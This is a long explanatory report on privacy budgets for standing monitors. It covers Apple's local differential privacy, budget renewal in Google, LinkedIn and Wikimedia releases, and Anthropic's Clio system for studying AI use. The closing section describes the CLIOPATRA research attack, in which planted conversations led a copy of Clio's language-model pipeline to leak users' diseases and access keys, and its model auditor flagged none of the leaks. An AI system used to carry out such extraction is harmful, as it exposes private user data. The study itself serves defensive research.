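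Cohen and colleagues proved that accuracy still depends on the number of checks when a small δ is allowed. They studied the threshold monitor problem, which is easier than counting. At most one event arrives per time step, and the monitor must not raise an alert while the total is below k/2 but must raise one by the time the total reaches k. In between, it may do either.

They showed that with ε = 0.1 and δ no larger than 1/(100k), no private monitor can do this with 99% reliability when k is at most half the logarithm of the number of steps. For hourly checks over a year, this rules out a threshold of four confirmed attacks. The sparse vector technique succeeds once k is a large enough multiple of the logarithm, so the threshold it needs grows with the number of checks as slowly as possible, up to a constant factor. That constant is large, and at ε = 0.1 the standard bound for a year of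 hourly checks is about 1,000 events.

The limit on δ is necessary because, if δ is large, a monitor can publish each event unaltered with probability δ and raise an alert when it has published one. This works for thresholds of about 1/δ, however long the run is, but it exposes some people's data completely.

The result also applies when the data stay fixed and the questions change. Suppose the classifier has given each of last month's n sessions a risk score between 0 and 1, and analysts ask one at a time how many sessions scored below a value they choose. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/n², the error over T questions must be at least half of n or half of log T, whichever is smaller. If the analysts submit all their questions at the start, the error can depend on T only through log* T, which barely grows as T increases. A company that fixes its risk levels in advance can therefore publish more accurate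 answers than one that lets analysts choose a new level after each result.

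## How did Apple set its privacy budget, and why was it criticised?

Apple set an ε for each record that a device sends and a limit on how many records it can send in a day, but no limit on the total over the device's life. Apple began collecting these records in 2016 to learn, for example, which emoji people use most. It uses the local model, in which each device adds noise to its data before sending it. Apple did not publish ε or the daily limit at first, and outside researchers had to reverse-engineer the software to find them.

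### Flipping bits on the device

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes Count Mean Sketch, a method that can estimate how often people use each emoji. Suppose a user who has opted in types an emoji. The phone randomly picks one of 65,536 hash functions, which are fixed rules that each turn any emoji into a number between 1 and 1,024. It writes a row of 1,024 bits, with a one at the position given by that number and zeros elsewhere, and flips each bit with a fixed probability. Later it sends Apple's server the noisy row and which hash function it used. The server adds the rows into a table called a sketch and corrects for the expected flips to get its estimates.

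Each bit goes through a form of randomised response, the coin-flip survey from the first section. Both ones and zeros must be able to flip. The simpler survey in Privacy Guides' *Differential Privacy* (2025) has no finite ε because only a "yes" can be false, so a "no" always reveals the truth.

Apple flips each bit with probability

1/(1 + e^(ε/2)).

ε is halved because replacing one emoji with another changes two bits of the row, the old position and the new one. Each change can shift the odds by a factor of e^(ε/2), so the two together can shift them by a factor of e^ε. At ε = 4, the flip probability is 11.9%, so about 122 of the 1,024 bits are flipped.

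Apple has published two formulas for the probability of flipping each bit. Its technical overview, *Differential Privacy*, gives 1/(1 + e^ε), while a copy on Apple's Japanese website gives 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). With the first formula, a stated ε of 4 would mean a flip probability of only 1.8%, or about 18 wrong bits, and the true ε would be 8. The proof in the full version of *Learning with Privacy at Scale* supports the second formula.

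The formula without the half is correct for Apple's other method, Hadamard Count Mean Sketch, which sends a single bit. The phone applies a transform that spreads the position of the 1 across the row. It then picks one entry at random, flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), and sends it. Only one bit can differ, so that bit can use the whole ε.

### Why local noise needs so many users

Each phone adds its own noise, so the total error grows with the number of records. In Apple's analysis of Count Mean Sketch, the main part of the variance for n records is

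n · e^(ε/2) / (e^(ε/2) − 1)².

For a million records at ε = 4, each emoji's estimated count has a standard deviation of about 430. If a trusted collector added Laplace noise to the true counts instead, the standard deviation would be about 0.7, regardless of the number of records.

If an emoji appears in one record in a thousand, Apple needs about 18 million records to estimate its count with a standard deviation of 10% of the true count, while a trusted collector needs about 7,000. At ε = 1, Apple would need nearly 400 million. A low ε would therefore have limited Apple to very common emoji, words and websites.

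### What researchers found inside macOS

In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked out how Apple managed the budget. They converted the compiled program back into readable code, traced it while it ran, and read its database, settings files and outgoing reports. They also typed emoji and made-up words and changed the settings to see how the output changed.

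The database held a table of seven balances. Five were for new words, emoji, links into apps, lookup hints and health data, one was a default, and one was a test entry. Each balance counted records, not ε. Every 18 hours, the program selected noisy records for a report and subtracted one from the matching balance for each. Another task topped up most balances once a day and the health balance once a week.

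In macOS 10.12.3, each record of a new word had an ε of 2, and each record of an emoji, app link or lookup hint had an ε of 1. Apple topped up the budget daily with two records for new words, ten for app links, and one each for emoji and lookup hints. The permitted privacy loss for these four applications was therefore 4 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 16 a day.

Unused balances rolled over, so skipping a day delayed the permitted loss without reducing it. In one of the researchers' examples, a user types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The program sends ten records in the first day's report and ten in the next, for a loss of 10 on each of those days instead of the usual 1.

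A budget of 16 a day permits a total of 5,840 over a year. The advanced composition formula from the first section does not lower that total, because at ε = 1 its second term alone is larger than the simple sum.

Tang and colleagues note, however, that app links did not yet seem to work on macOS, so the actual loss there was at most 6 a day. An iPhone with iOS 10.1.1 did send app links, but its older settings allowed only one new word a day, so its loss could reach 14 a day.

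The figures for new words may be too low. The researchers saw the program flip each bit with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%. If two bits of the row can differ, as in Count Mean Sketch, that corresponds to an ε of 4, not 2. The later overview also lists 4 for word suggestions, so the 2 and the 4 may describe the same noise. The daily total would then be 20 instead of 16.

Apple had made the system hard for others to abuse. For example, if someone edited the settings to give a record an ε above 2, the program reset ε to 1 and effectively kept the record out of reports. But Apple could change the limits in any software update. Between macOS 10.12.1 and 10.12.3, it raised the daily allowance for new words from one record to two.

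A test version of iOS 11 raised the permitted privacy loss by at least 29 a day. The daily limit for emoji rose from one record at ε = 1 to ten at ε = 2, which added 19, and new reports about visited websites added 10. The researchers also twice saw a budget balance jump to the number of days since the system had created it. They could not explain this, but suspected that Apple's server might have triggered it.

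Apple's critics praised the company for using differential privacy at all, but considered a privacy loss of 16 a day far above what researchers usually call reasonable. They asked Apple to publish its code and let users adjust the rate of privacy loss.

### The limits that Apple published

Apple disputed the findings and said the system protected users far better than the researchers acknowledged. It later published an overview that lists the ε and the daily limit for each feature. The table compares these settings with the ones Tang and colleagues found.

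| Data | macOS 10.12.3: ε per record | macOS 10.12.3: records allowed | Overview: ε per record | Overview: records allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 a day | 4 | 2 a day |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 a day | 4 | 2 a day |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 a day | 4 | 1 a day |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 a day | Not listed | Not listed |
| Types of health data | 1 | 2 a week | 2 | 1 a day |
| Websites that drain the battery | Not listed | Not listed | 4 | 2 a day |
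| Websites where users want videos to play automatically | Not listed | Not listed | 4 | 2 a day |

The published limits add up to an ε of 38 a day, or 30 if new words and lookup hints share their two records. Another version, Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, lists an ε of 8 for automatic video, but the total stays the same because the limit of two records covers all website data. A single record can raise a 50% suspicion to at most 98% with an ε of 4, or 99.97% with an ε of 8.

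Apple's defence also relies on protections other than ε. Collection is opt-in, and users can inspect the reports on their own devices. The reports contain no device identifier, and Apple discards the IP address when a report arrives. Its server then removes any link between records from the same person and shuffles their order. Each position in the row also corresponds to many emoji or websites, so even a row without noise would not identify one item with certainty.

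Access Now, a digital rights group, credited Apple for these measures in *Differential privacy, part 3*. It thought that even malicious Apple employees would find it nearly impossible to learn much about one user. It also praised Apple for making related data share a budget, as all health reports do.

Access Now objected to the refills. Google's system for the Chrome browser had a permanent budget for repeated reports of the same value, whereas Apple kept refilling its balances. Access Now concluded that privacy loss, as measured by ε, was unbounded in the long run, and that Apple's own paper did not refute this. It also criticised Apple for advertising differential privacy for more than a year before releasing the critical details.

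Deleting old data limits the damage from a later breach. Apple keeps the records for at most 18 months, so someone who broke in would find up to about 550 emoji records per user, with a combined ε of about 2,200. Deletion does not limit what Apple could learn as the records arrive.

### What an attacker could learn in practice

A large ε does not prove that data are unsafe. In *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, Francis argues that nobody can tell from Apple's figures how easily a user could be identified, because ε is only a worst-case bound. Francis's research group had collected statistics from more than 13,000 users at ε = 1, and believed it could have collected far more without coming close to identifying anyone. Francis faults Apple for overselling its system and keeping it secret, but mainly blames researchers for promising both strong privacy and useful data.

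Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, measured the leakage directly. Their attacker tries to infer a user's general preference, such as the skin tone they usually pick for emoji, from a series of that user's noisy records. The attacker sorts the emoji into pools by skin tone, then uses a statistical model to calculate how likely the records would be if each pool were the user's favourite. A consistent preference shows up over many records, even though each one reveals little.

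The attack was tested on 150,000 simulated users at ε = 4, with one record a day and six skin tones, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time. An attacker who knew roughly how popular each emoji was guessed right 29% of the time after a week and 64% after six months. The attack also reliably estimates how likely each guess is to be right. After 90 days, its guesses were all correct for the 5% of users with the highest estimates.

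The attack was much more accurate when the attacker knew how popular each emoji was. Without that information, the attacker got only 31% right after six months. Apple built its system to estimate this kind of popularity, so Apple would be in the best position to carry out the attack.

For websites, the attacker tried to infer a user's political leaning from visits to 60 news sites, sorted into five groups from left to right. The researchers used ε = 8, the higher of the two published values for automatic video. After 90 records, the attack was right 91% of the time for a strongly partisan user for whom news sites made up a fifth of visits. For someone who read a wide mix of news sites, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. On a score that averages accuracy over all levels of confidence, the attack reached 0.96, compared with 0.99 without noise, so the noise at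 this ε offered almost no protection.

The researchers also ran the emoji attack on real tweets, drawn from 18 million posted by 42,000 people. They included only people who had posted at least one emoji that comes in several skin tones. After 180 records, the attack was correct about 83% of the time for the 20% of these users with the highest-confidence predictions. Gadotti and colleagues note that the experiment was not designed to measure what share of Apple's users would be vulnerable.

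These results support part of Francis's argument. After 90 emoji records, the combined ε is 360, which would allow near certainty about everyone, yet the attack still made many mistakes. But the leakage grew with each record, as the composition rules predict, and was worst for users with strong preferences, who may need protection most.

### Does separating the records restore a bound?

The attack needs to know which records came from the same user, and Apple says that it discards this information. If it does, an attacker who gets the stored data can only use one record at a time. Gadotti and colleagues reply that this protection depends on trusting Apple, which the local model is meant to make unnecessary. Apple could follow its policy for years and then begin keeping one person's records together. They add that if Apple reliably removed every link, it could usually collect the original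 data without noise and still protect privacy.

Some records, however, can identify a person without being linked to other records. For example, a made-up word that only one family uses may reveal who wrote it. The noise still helps with such words, and it limits what anyone can learn from a single intercepted report.

Mixing reports from many people can also give a formal guarantee, called shuffled differential privacy. Suppose a million people answer a yes-or-no question every day, and each phone flips its answer with probability 1.8%, so that ε = 4. An independent shuffler mixes the answers before Apple receives them, so Apple learns only how many were yes. Even if Apple knew everyone else's true answer, the flips would give that count a standard deviation of about 133, while one person can change it by at most one.

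Under the conditions for Gaussian noise, this gives an ε of roughly 0.025 per day, with δ at one in a million. If the same people answer every day, the total ε is about 0.6 after a year and about 2 after ten years. If the answers are linked, simple addition gives a total of 1,460 after a year and 14,600 after ten. Mixing can therefore keep the total privacy loss small for a very long time, although the loss still grows.

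The benefit depends on the number of people. With a thousand people instead of a million, the standard deviation is only about 4, and the daily ε is at least about 1. The exact figures would differ for Apple's longer records, but anything that separates people into smaller groups weakens the protection. Tang and colleagues found that Apple's reports revealed which features a person used and in what language, so a report in a rare language belongs to a much smaller group and is less protected.

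In the system that Apple described in 2017, its own server shuffled the records, so users still had to trust Apple. With an outside shuffler, users would have to trust that party instead, and Apple could link the records again if the two worked together. A chain of independent servers, called a mix network, would be safer but is very hard to run. Apple and Google did use shuffled differential privacy for their COVID-19 exposure notifications.

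Apple later adopted a related method for its Photos app, because local noise had revealed only the strongest patterns. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes how it learns which kinds of photos people take at popular places. Each phone picks one place-category pair, flips some bits, and splits the result into two encrypted shares that are meaningless on their own. Two separate server components each add up one set of shares and release the sum only if enough devices contributed. Apple used groups of 150,000 devices.

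With this method, reading a single phone's record requires both decryption keys. Apple's guarantee covered one set of statistics at a time, and Apple listed accounting across several sets as a next step, so better mixing left the total lifetime privacy loss unresolved.

### What Apple says about Apple Intelligence

In April 2025, Apple extended differential privacy to Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, to learn what people commonly ask for when they create custom emoji, called Genmoji. Apple randomly polls participating phones on whether a certain fragment of a prompt has appeared on them, and each phone sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple says it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

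For longer texts such as emails, Apple writes artificial messages and turns each one into a list of numbers that captures its topic, language and length. Participating phones compare these lists with a few of the user's recent emails, which stay on the phone, and send Apple a noisy signal for the closest match. Apple learns which artificial messages are chosen most often and can use them to train or test its models.

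Apple's description of these methods gives no ε, no limit on how often it asks each phone, and no lifetime total. The threshold of "hundreds of people" is not enough to work out the privacy guarantee without them. For a yes-or-no question with randomised response, an estimate from a million phones at ε = 4 has a standard deviation of about 140, compared with about 100 for 10,000 phones at ε = 1. In both cases, a few hundred people would have to use a term before it stood out from the noise, but the second design gives each user a far stronger guarantee.

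MacRumors reported in *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) that Apple planned to use these techniques for more features, including Writing Tools and Image Playground. Apple's later notice, *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025), lists differential privacy as one of several ways to protect personal data. Apple's September 2026 notice about Apple Intelligence mentions only "privacy-preserving techniques" for collecting trends. Neither notice gives a value for ε.

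Apple has also begun to ask for data that a privacy budget for noisy reports does not cover, even if its ε is small. In iOS 27, released in September 2026, Apple invites users of its new Siri to share audio and text. According to Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, Apple already collected this type of data from people who agreed, but will now also use it to train its foundation models, the large models behind Apple Intelligence. In 2025, Apple had said it did not train these models on users' private data. Reviewers may examine what users share, according to reporting quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*.

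### What to ask about a standing monitor

Apple's case suggests four questions for any organisation that plans to publish or collect statistics indefinitely:

- **What is the ε for each item?** The answer should include the noise formula, because Apple's two formulas give different guarantees for the same stated ε.
- **How many items can one person contribute in a given period?** An ε of 1 per record became 10 a day for app links.
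- **What is the most that one person can lose over the system's whole life?** If there is no limit, the organisation should say so, and show how the total grows after one year and after ten.
- **Who can change these numbers?** The organisation should announce any increase in advance and count earlier losses towards the new total.

Outsiders could check Apple's answers because Apple's software added the noise and stored the budget balances on devices they owned. The company in the running example adds noise on its own servers, so its customers could not repeat what Tang and colleagues did. They would need an independent auditor who could inspect the code, the record of budget use and every change to the limits.

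## Is it defensible to renew a privacy budget every day or month?

Like Apple, which renews its budget daily, many organisations that publish statistics indefinitely state ε for a day or a month of someone's activity, then start again with a full budget. The table compares five deployments, using parameters from *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines maintains. The last column gives the sum of the privacy losses over a year for someone whose data enter every release.

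| Deployment | ε | What that ε covers | Renewal | Simple sum over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's COVID-19 mobility reports | 2.64 | One user's day | Daily | 964 |
| LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API | 34.9 | One member, for one analyst and one month | Monthly | 419 per analyst |
| Wikimedia page views (since February 2023) | 0.72 | One user's day | Daily | 263 |
| Windows app-usage telemetry | 1.672 | Six hours of one user's activity | Every six hours | 2,441 |
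| Google Trends | 2 | One user and one query | None stated | Depends on the number of queries |

Windows uses the local model, so its ε limits what Microsoft itself can learn. The other four rely on a trusted collector.

Google's mobility reports showed how visits to places such as parks and workplaces changed during the pandemic. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) explains how Google divided the privacy budget. A visit to a park counted towards national, state and county totals, with ε of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.22, or 0.44 in total. Google counted at most four combinations of place type and location per person per day at each level, for a total of 1.76. Time at home and presence at work each used another 0.44, bringing the daily total to 2.64. This excludes the extra budget, typically 10% of the usual amount, that Google used when it changed how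 it computed a metric.

LinkedIn's system lets marketers ask which articles its members engage with, and each marketer has a separate monthly privacy budget. Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API*, state that this design assumes analysts do not collude. Two analysts who pooled their answers could cause a total privacy loss (epsilon) of up to 69.8 for the same member in a month. One analyst might reach the same figure alone by spending two months' budgets on the same data, because LinkedIn keeps the data for 30 days. If the budget renews on the first of the month, the analyst can query an article that a member read on 20 January both in January and again in February.

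Google Trends uses differential privacy to choose which searches to display as trending, and it produces the data as a stream. The published privacy unit doesn't specify a time period, so it is unclear whether a search repeated next year falls under the same ε of 2. Someone who searches for 50 different things has a combined ε bound of 100.

### Sixty reports about the same skills

A renewal period can also be misleading when each new release reuses old data. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (2020) describes a monthly report on the skills that employers need, with an ε of 0.1 for each report. Desfontaines counts three reports that use any one month of a member's skills data, for a total ε of 0.3.

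However, every report covers the previous five years. A member who lists the same skills throughout that time contributes the same facts to 60 reports, for a total ε of 60 × 0.1 = 6. An ε of 0.3 can raise a 50% suspicion to at most 57%, whereas an ε of 6 can raise it to 99.8%. Over so few reports, the advanced composition formula lowers the total only slightly, to 5.6 with a δ of one in a billion.

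Desfontaines warns that the LinkedIn paper can be read in other ways, and that no exact guarantee is possible because one processing step has no differential privacy. Even so, the skills reports have an ε of 0.3 for a fact that lasts a month and 6 for one that lasts five years, so the renewal period alone is not enough to judge a system.

### Why organisations renew their budgets

Someone might visit a park in the same county every day. Google added Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 6.4 to each county's daily number of park visitors.

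A fixed lifetime budget would protect this person well, but it would soon end the service. At Google's noise level, a lifetime ε of 2.64 would have covered one day of reports. Spreading that budget over ten years, with the daily values of ε simply added together, would raise the noise in the county count to about 23,500. Using Gaussian noise with δ at one in a million would lower that to several hundred, which is tolerable for a large city but too much for a rural county. Even then, the budget would run out after ten years.

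Google could instead have removed each person from the data once that person's privacy budget ran out. The published number of park visits would have fallen even if nobody had changed their habits, as would happen with any lifetime contribution cap.

Supporters of renewal can also argue that the yearly sums in the table exaggerate the loss. Part of the exaggeration comes from simple addition. Wikimedia does its accounting in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that measures loss with a parameter ρ (rho). The values of ρ add up over releases, and a standard formula converts the total to

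ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Each day of page views uses ρ = 0.015, so a year uses 5.475. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that converts to an ε of about 21, whereas simple addition gives 263. The lower figure is still a weak guarantee, because it allows the odds to shift by a factor of more than a billion.

The rest of the exaggeration comes from assuming an observer who knows everything about everyone else. Suppose such an observer saw the noisy county counts and wanted to know whether our visitor goes to the park every day or never. The observer would guess right 55% of the time from one day's count and 93% of the time from the average of a year of counts.

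A more realistic observer does not know who else was there. If the county has about 5,000 park visitors a day and that number varies randomly by about 70, the variation hides one person far better than the noise does. An observer with a year of counts would guess correctly only about 55% of the time, even if they knew the long-run average for everyone else. Google also published percentage changes instead of counts and dropped any figure based on a noisy count of fewer than 100 people.

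*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives this argument some formal support. It compares what an attacker can learn from a release with what the attacker could have learned if one person's information had been removed beforehand. For the 2020 US census, this comparison gives different guarantees for different kinds of inference, so a single overall ε is not the only meaningful way to describe the protection. By the same reasoning, the total ε for a year is not always the right measure of what an attacker can learn about one day.

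The remaining argument is that old data matter less. Where someone ate lunch three years ago is rarely sensitive today, and privacy expiration builds this idea into the guarantee. Rogers and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they list "data churn" among their assumptions for refreshing budgets. As LinkedIn deletes old records and adds new ones, next month's budget applies mostly to different data.

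### What a renewed budget does not protect

The argument that data goes stale with age fails for the park visitor, because last year's visits still show where this person will probably be tomorrow. The argument from LinkedIn's churn has the same limit. If a member reads about the same illness every month, each month's new records repeat the same information.

Habits also weaken the protection that a daily budget gives to a single day. The budget treats each day as a separate secret, but when a person's behaviour never changes, every day's data reveals the same secret. Suppose the observer wants to know whether our visitor was in the park on 3 May. The daily guarantee holds exactly as stated, since deleting the data for 3 May would hardly change the observer's conclusion, but that is because the other 364 days already give the answer.

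The renewal period matters most for lasting conditions. *Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset* (Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes a release that protects each user's symptom searches on any one day with an ε of 1.68. That works for someone who looks up a headache once. But someone with a chronic illness may search for the same symptom all year, and simply adding the daily values gives an ε of about 613.

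Near and Darais offer a useful test in the 2023 draft of the NIST guidelines. It takes two statements about a person that an attacker might want to tell apart and checks whether the protected unit covers the whole difference between them. "Went to the park on 3 May" and "stayed at home on 3 May" differ by one day, so a daily budget covers the difference. "Goes every day" and "never goes" differ by hundreds of days, so the stated ε does not cover the difference. The draft warns that limits which reset periodically "can be much weaker" than a total limit. A monthly limit has the same problem with anything a person does every month.

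The objection to worst-case sums is stronger, but it depends on facts the operator does not control. In a county with few park visitors, or for a customer whose competitors are few and well known, an observer may be able to guess everyone else's behaviour. The protection then comes from the noise alone, and repeated releases weaken that protection. An operator who relies on observers' ignorance should state that assumption separately, instead of presenting the daily ε as the whole guarantee.

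Renewal is therefore defensible for facts that last no longer than the renewal period, such as one visit or one search. It is a poor basis for promising to protect habits, health or long-term business activity. Longer renewal periods reduce the problem. According to Desfontaines, Microsoft appears to have a standard of ε = 4 for every six months of a user's data when it trains models with differential privacy, which adds up to ε = 8 a year.

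### Reusing a noisy answer

If the true answer never changes, a device can store one noisy answer and repeat it, as described in the first section. Researchers call this memoisation, and Google used it in RAPPOR, its now-retired system for collecting statistics from Chrome.

Suppose a browser reports once a day whether its user has a setting switched on, and gives the wrong answer with a probability of 27%. Each report has an ε of 1. If the browser stores its first answer and repeats it each day, the total ε stays at 1 for as long as the setting stays the same.

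Stored answers create a smaller problem, because a long noisy answer that never changes can be used to identify the device across reports. RAPPOR therefore added a second layer of fresh noise to each report, so that two reports from the same browser would usually differ.

A trusted collector that adds the noise can achieve the same effect. *PriPeARL* (2018), LinkedIn's framework for advertising statistics, uses a fixed rule to generate noise that looks random, so repeating a question produces the same answer. The engagement system also gives the same answer to questions repeated on the same day, but it loads new data daily.

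Problems arise when the true answer changes. In the browser example, the device stores one noisy answer for "on" and another for "off". When the user changes the setting, there is a 61% chance that the two stored answers differ, in which case the daily report flips and stays flipped. Without a second layer of noise, the report flips only when the setting changes, so a collector who sees a flip knows for certain that the setting changed and on which day. No finite ε bounds that privacy loss. The collector can't be certain which way the setting changed, but would guess correctly 88% of the time.

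Adding fresh noise to each report of the stored answer makes it harder to tell when the answer changed, because the collector needs several reports from before and after the change to notice it. If the new answer lasts for months, the collector will have enough reports. Storing answers therefore protects people whose answers never change, but it doesn't hide a single lasting change.

Numbers that vary a little every day are harder still. Microsoft Research's *Collecting telemetry data privately* deals with the time people spend in an app, which might differ by half an hour from one day to the next. If the device stored a separate answer for every possible number of minutes, it would need a new answer almost every day. Microsoft Research considers the combined privacy guarantee after 100 rounds of fresh noise usually too weak to be reasonable.

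Its solution is to send one bit and round the time at random:

1. The device divides the scale into steps, say of 60 minutes, and stores one noisy bit for each step. The bit is more likely to be 1 for longer times.
2. It also draws a random number between 0 and 60 once and keeps it permanently.
3. Each day it adds that number to the minutes of use and rounds down to the nearest step.
4. It sends the stored bit for that step.

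If someone uses the app for 130 minutes, their device has a five-in-six chance of rounding to 120 and a one-in-six chance of rounding to 180. The average is still 130, so rounding adds no systematic error to Microsoft's estimate, however wide the steps. If a person's use stays between 115 and 145 minutes, there is an even chance that the device always rounds to the same value and so sends the same bit every time. Otherwise it switches between two neighbouring values, whose stored bits may also be the same.

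With this method, a Windows user with steady habits would have a privacy loss far below the 2,441 a year in the table. The method does not hide large changes. If someone loses a job and stops using a work app, their usage moves to a distant step, and a bit that was constant for months may flip.

### Spending budget when the population changes

Memoisation avoids new privacy loss when one person's data stay the same. *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Roth and colleagues, 2018) presents an approach that avoids it when the population as a whole stays the same. The paper argues that existing deployments give no meaningful guarantee over long periods when they collect the data again at regular intervals with methods meant for a single use.

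In this scheme, the server keeps publishing its last estimate until enough devices indicate that it is out of date. Each device compares its own recent data with that estimate and sends a noisy vote on whether to update. A device that sees no need for an update votes at random, in a way that does not depend on the details of its data. Voting uses a device's privacy budget only in rounds when the device really votes for an update, and each device has a limited number of such votes. If the server receives enough votes, it asks every device for a new noisy estimate, which uses more of the budget.

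The privacy loss therefore grows with the number of changes in the population, not the number of rounds. If each update used an ε of 0.1 per person, a lifetime budget of 1 would cover ten updates, whether they took ten weeks or ten years.

Under this scheme, a person whose behaviour never changes can go through years of checks with almost no privacy loss, provided the population is stable. In an unstable population, the same person must send a new estimate at every update, and so loses privacy because other people changed. The scheme also assumes that users belong to groups whose behaviour shifts together. One person's unusual week uses up some of that person's votes but cannot cause an update, and a change in a small group may go unnoticed because the noise hides its votes.

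As with the sparse vector technique, periods with little change use little of the privacy budget, but a long series of real changes can exhaust it. The scheme limits how many changes the system can report instead of renewing the budget on a set date.

### What should organisations disclose?

All of these designs still require choosing a total, and outsiders can judge that choice only if they know the total. NIST's final guidelines, published in March 2025, are meant to help organisations evaluate claims about differential privacy and do not set a maximum ε. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness. The 2023 draft was clearer on renewal. It described the safest default as protecting everything a person does, or limiting their total contribution to achieve the same protection. It also asked anyone who chose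 a weaker unit to assess whether it still covers the real risks.

*Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, a prototype label similar to those on food, goes further and marks certain values as "non-ideal", including an ε above 20 and units that cover less than a month of one person's activity. Four of the five deployments in the table would get at least one such mark: the mobility reports, Wikimedia and Windows for their short units, and LinkedIn for its ε. But these thresholds are crude, because a monthly budget of 20 would pass both even though it adds up to 240 a year, about the same as Wikimedia's 263.

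Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public Epsilon Registry in 2019, where organisations would list their parameters and learn from each other. Until it existed, engineers had few sources besides blogs and shared spreadsheets. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) reports that these few data points were becoming de facto benchmarks.

The registry now exists as the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry. The start-up Oblivious began a prototype in 2024, and OpenDP, an open-source project led from Harvard, helped turn it into the public version announced in September 2025. By December it had more than 30 entries. Each can record the privacy unit, parameters and method, and the reasons for choosing them.

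NIST has proposed hosting the registry and took public comments until 5 December 2025. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, a February 2026 presentation, described plans to launch it at NIST around August. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* (2026) reported that NIST's final decision was still pending.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, banned noise in official statistics at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, as reported in MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The order leaves those agencies to publish less detailed figures or none. It does not apply to companies that might use the registry.

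Disclosure could also make poor choices more common. In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) asked 16 practitioners to try a prototype registry with 21 deployments. The participants thought more highly of deployments that gave more detail, which is a reason for organisations to be open. They also saw a risk that popular but inferior settings would become standard, and that new entries would attract regulators' attention. Daily renewal is already popular enough for the first risk to apply.

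OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* sorts entries into tiers by how much detail they disclose, not by the quality of the deployment, so a tier doesn't show whether renewing a budget is defensible. An entry could thoroughly document a daily budget that allows a yearly privacy loss in the hundreds.

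## What do current systems for studying AI use guarantee over time?

Anthropic and Google have built systems that study how people use AI, and these are the existing systems most similar to the flag monitor in the running example. A flag count rises only for behaviour the classifier already recognises. A system that summarises conversations can also find misuse nobody thought to look for, but free text is much harder to protect than a count. Several of Google's systems have formal privacy budgets, while Anthropic's has none. Neither company has published a limit on one person's total privacy loss over years of releases.

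### Clio: layers of protection without a budget

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done, while leaving out personal details. The system groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Another model, also instructed to omit private information, writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster. Finally, a model audits the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

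Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. Anthropic has used it for work close to what an early-warning system has to do. The company has watched for unexpected behaviour after launches and before major world events, and it found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

None of these layers has an ε. Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees difficult to apply to rich text, so they tested the output instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. This is good evidence about ordinary conversations, but little evidence about what a determined attacker could extract.

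Unlike a privacy budget, a minimum cluster size also does not limit the total privacy loss over several releases. If two large clusters differ by one person, the subtraction described in the first section still works. Even a single release can reveal a small group. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, although the system withheld that category. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

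### What an attack on a copy of Clio recovered

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests Clio against an outsider who can add conversations to the data and read the published summaries. The researchers attacked a copy on their own computers, not Anthropic's live system. They targeted 100 invented medical conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The attacker knew the target user's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the user's disease.

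In the worst case, a copy of Clio running on Qwen models, the attacker recovered the medical history from 65% of the target conversations, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic had written Clio's instructions for Claude. With Claude models, the attacker gave an answer for 17% of the targets and was right every time. Guessing the same number of diseases from the known facts alone would have been right about 24% of the time.

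The share of targets exposed fell as the sample grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the copy used Claude models, it was 26% with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The attacker's answers about that 2% were still all correct.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the auditing step on 163 summaries that revealed a target's disease. The auditor flagged none of them, and more than half received the highest privacy score.

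The attack also recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 artificial coding requests. This matters for agents, which often need such keys to do their work. However, each request included an instruction to keep the key exactly as written, so keys in real requests might leak less often.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have also published studies of AI use that rely on removing personal details and combining data from many users. OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues expect these systems to have similar weaknesses but did not test them.

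### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on who can use the system. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

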